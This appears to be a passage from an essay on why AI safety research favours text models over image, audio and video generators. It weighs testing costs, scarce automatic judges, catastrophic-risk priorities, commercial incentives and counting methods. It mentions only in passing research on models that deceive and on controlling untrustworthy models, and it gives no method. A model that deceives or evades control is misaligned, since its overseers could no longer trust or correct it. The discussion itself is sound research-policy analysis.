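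A late start doesn't justify the imbalance either. Weidinger and colleagues stress that the focus on text was not based on a systematic assessment of where harm was likely. They expected speech generators to work worse for some dialects, because the training recordings probably overrepresent others, but found no test of this. They also cite evidence that misinformation is more convincing with sound and pictures than in text.

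### Expensive tests and late judges

Video is expensive to test, mostly because people have to watch it. Three experts labelled clips for Jiang and colleagues, making a total of 97,776 judgements. At 20 seconds each, that is about 540 hours of work, much of it spent on disturbing material. Weidinger and colleagues describe human rating as costly, slow and risky for the raters.

The time needed to generate clips can be a manageable obstacle. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean safety benchmark, ran each video prompt only once on Google's Veo 2 because the service allowed ten generations a minute. At that rate, one clip for each of the 11,024 requests in Multi2AV-Safety would take about 18 hours, which is inconvenient for a team that wants many repeats but hardly prohibitive. The price per clip may be a bigger obstacle than the time.

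Rauh and colleagues found almost no safety tests for either audio or video, which doesn't support the idea that cost is the main reason for the lack of research. A short recording takes far less computing to generate than a video, so if cost were the main reason, audio should have had many more tests. Cost probably affects the quality of tests more than their number. *AssurAI*, for example, judged each Veo clip from a single frame and didn't check its automatic judges against human judgments.

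Automatic judges make tests cheaper, so a shortage of good ones probably slows research. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1% studied people, which suggests that researchers favour questions a computer can score. Image researchers had usable classifiers by 2022, but judges for video came later. Jiang and colleagues compared their own filter with eight existing models. Two accepted only text, three accepted text and images, and the three that accepted video all dated from 2025 or 2026.

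Audio researchers also had less material for training and testing judges. *OmniGuard* (2025), a filter for several media, got some of its audio training data by converting 10,000 text prompts to speech. Such recordings help a filter recognise harmful words, but not a cloned voice or a threatening tone. Its tests on combinations of media had 5,040 examples for text with images, 2,264 for text with video and only 350 for text with audio.

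The timing supports this explanation, but a lack of interest in audio could also have caused the shortage of judges, because researchers build judges for subjects they already care about.

Legal limits on testing explain much less of the shortage of research. They are a serious obstacle to testing whether models generate sexual images of children, but they don't stop researchers from testing whether a speech generator handles Nigerian accents badly or a video generator favours men.

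### Catastrophic risk

Many people who work on AI safety worry most about systems that could carry out cyberattacks, escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Language models and agents are much closer to having those abilities than image generators are. If this concern causes the research gap, we would expect organisations founded to prevent catastrophe to concentrate on text even when media generators are very popular.

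The list of organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits that prediction, but its selection rule weakens this evidence. Company policies are better evidence. Silva notes that developers' published frameworks for severe risks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and usually contain no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. These frameworks influence which tests a company builds, and most give it little reason to measure stereotypes in pictures.

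The published papers are harder to interpret. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by models, or methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72%. Catastrophic risk may therefore influence research less than its prominence suggests. But Silva's categories record a paper's subject, not its author's motive, and a researcher may study interpretability because it could one day reveal a deceptive model.

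### Small firms, closed services and commercial incentives

Another explanation is that many media generators come from small firms with few safety staff. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It scored 186 developers' reports from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (detailed evaluation) on seven subjects. Stability AI, best known for Stable Diffusion, scored higher overall than some makers of text models, but most of its points came from reporting energy use and costs. The last column below averages only the four subjects closest to safety: bias, sensitive content, differences in performance between groups, and privacy.

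| Developer | All seven subjects | Four subjects closest to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Stability AI | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| AI21 Labs | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On those four subjects, Stability AI had the lowest average of the 16 developers in the published sample, just below AI21 Labs. But Stability AI is only one media company, and it has also released language models. The scores measure what a company publishes, which may differ from what it tests. But a non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that it lacked the staff for such evaluations, so a developer's size probably matters somewhat.

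A shortage of staff can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also exists inside large companies. It is unlikely to explain, for example, the lack of published results on demographic bias for OpenAI's Images 2.5.

Commercial incentives explain that omission better. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others said that companies prioritize sensitive content because it threatens their reputation, and care less about bias. Such incentives would lead to many tests for nudity and gore and few for stereotypes, which is what OpenAI's image cards contain. However, the evidence comes from ten interviews that weren't specifically about media generators.

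Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives for gaps in company research. Only 4% of the company papers in their sample dealt with high-stakes areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and copyright. But the share for university papers was only 6%, so the profit motive can't explain most of the neglect.

Limited access may be part of the universities' problem. Companies can see users' requests, records of safety failures and fine-tuning data, but outside researchers usually can't, which makes it hard for them to study how people misuse any commercial system. The leading chat models are closed too, though, so access alone doesn't explain why researchers test text models more. Access has more influence on which media generators they choose. Much of the work on concept removal still uses early versions of Stable Diffusion because anyone can download and alter them.

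### Research under other names

The counts may also leave out much relevant work. People who detect deepfakes, authenticate recordings for courts or search for child abuse images often work in media forensics, computer security or child protection, and may never call what they do AI safety. Weidinger and colleagues counted only tests that someone had applied to a generator, which was sensible for their question but makes the expertise available for video look smaller than it is.

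The choice of conferences has a similar effect, because Silva's ten include none that specialise in vision or speech. In Barnett's review, 53 of the 171 audio papers (31%) came from three speech and signal-processing publications, while only 11 came from NeurIPS and ICML, two large conferences that Silva did include. A count based on general AI conferences would therefore miss much of the research on audio.

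Definitions matter as much as venues. Silva's ethics category includes 949 papers on privacy, 690 on representational harm and social bias, 190 on copyright, consent and provenance, and 187 on misinformation. These 2,016 papers almost equal the number of all the safety papers. Many of them concern text or ordinary classifiers, so the total doesn't prove that media receive enough attention, but it does show that "AI safety" is a poor search term for measuring that attention.

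Work in neighbouring fields, such as media forensics, can't fully replace safety research on generators. A forensic tool can help detect a fake after someone has made it, but it doesn't show developers how often their model will produce one. A fair count of safety research would include both kinds of work and report them separately.

### Is the emphasis on text a mistake?

Some prominent researchers defend putting catastrophic risk first. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that other issues would no longer matter if humanity went extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva quotes both remarks, which date from 2023. Neither man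 was discussing image or audio generators, but their argument is a reason to focus research on the systems most likely to surpass human intelligence, currently language models and agents.

Silva replies that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that harm to Black people is already severe. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts. Strauss and colleagues want more research on the effects of products already in use. Topics other than media generators could also use more attention. *Brainrot* argues for work on addiction and the loss of human skills, which it found in only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025.

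Both sides argue mostly about how bad the harms are, but that isn't enough to decide where the next research team should go. The team's likely effect matters too:

gain from one more team = size of the harm × share of it the team would prevent

Someone can agree with Hinton that uncontrolled agents are the greater threat and still want more research on abusive images, provided that the work on images is neglected enough for a new team to make a large difference. Suppose the expected harm from agents is 1,000 times that from images, and a team could prevent one millionth of the harm from agents. The team would prevent more harm by working on images if it could prevent more than one thousandth of the harm they cause.

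Defenders of the current focus on text can also point out that this work often protects other media, so some of it is also media safety research. For example, GPT-4o's training to refuse written requests carried over to most spoken ones, and language models now screen the prompts for image generators.

But this benefit has limits, since better refusals in text won't help detect a video that flickers dangerously, a voice cloned from a real person, or a generator that draws nearly every unnamed person as white. New research on media would probably be most useful for problems like these, where progress on language models helps least.
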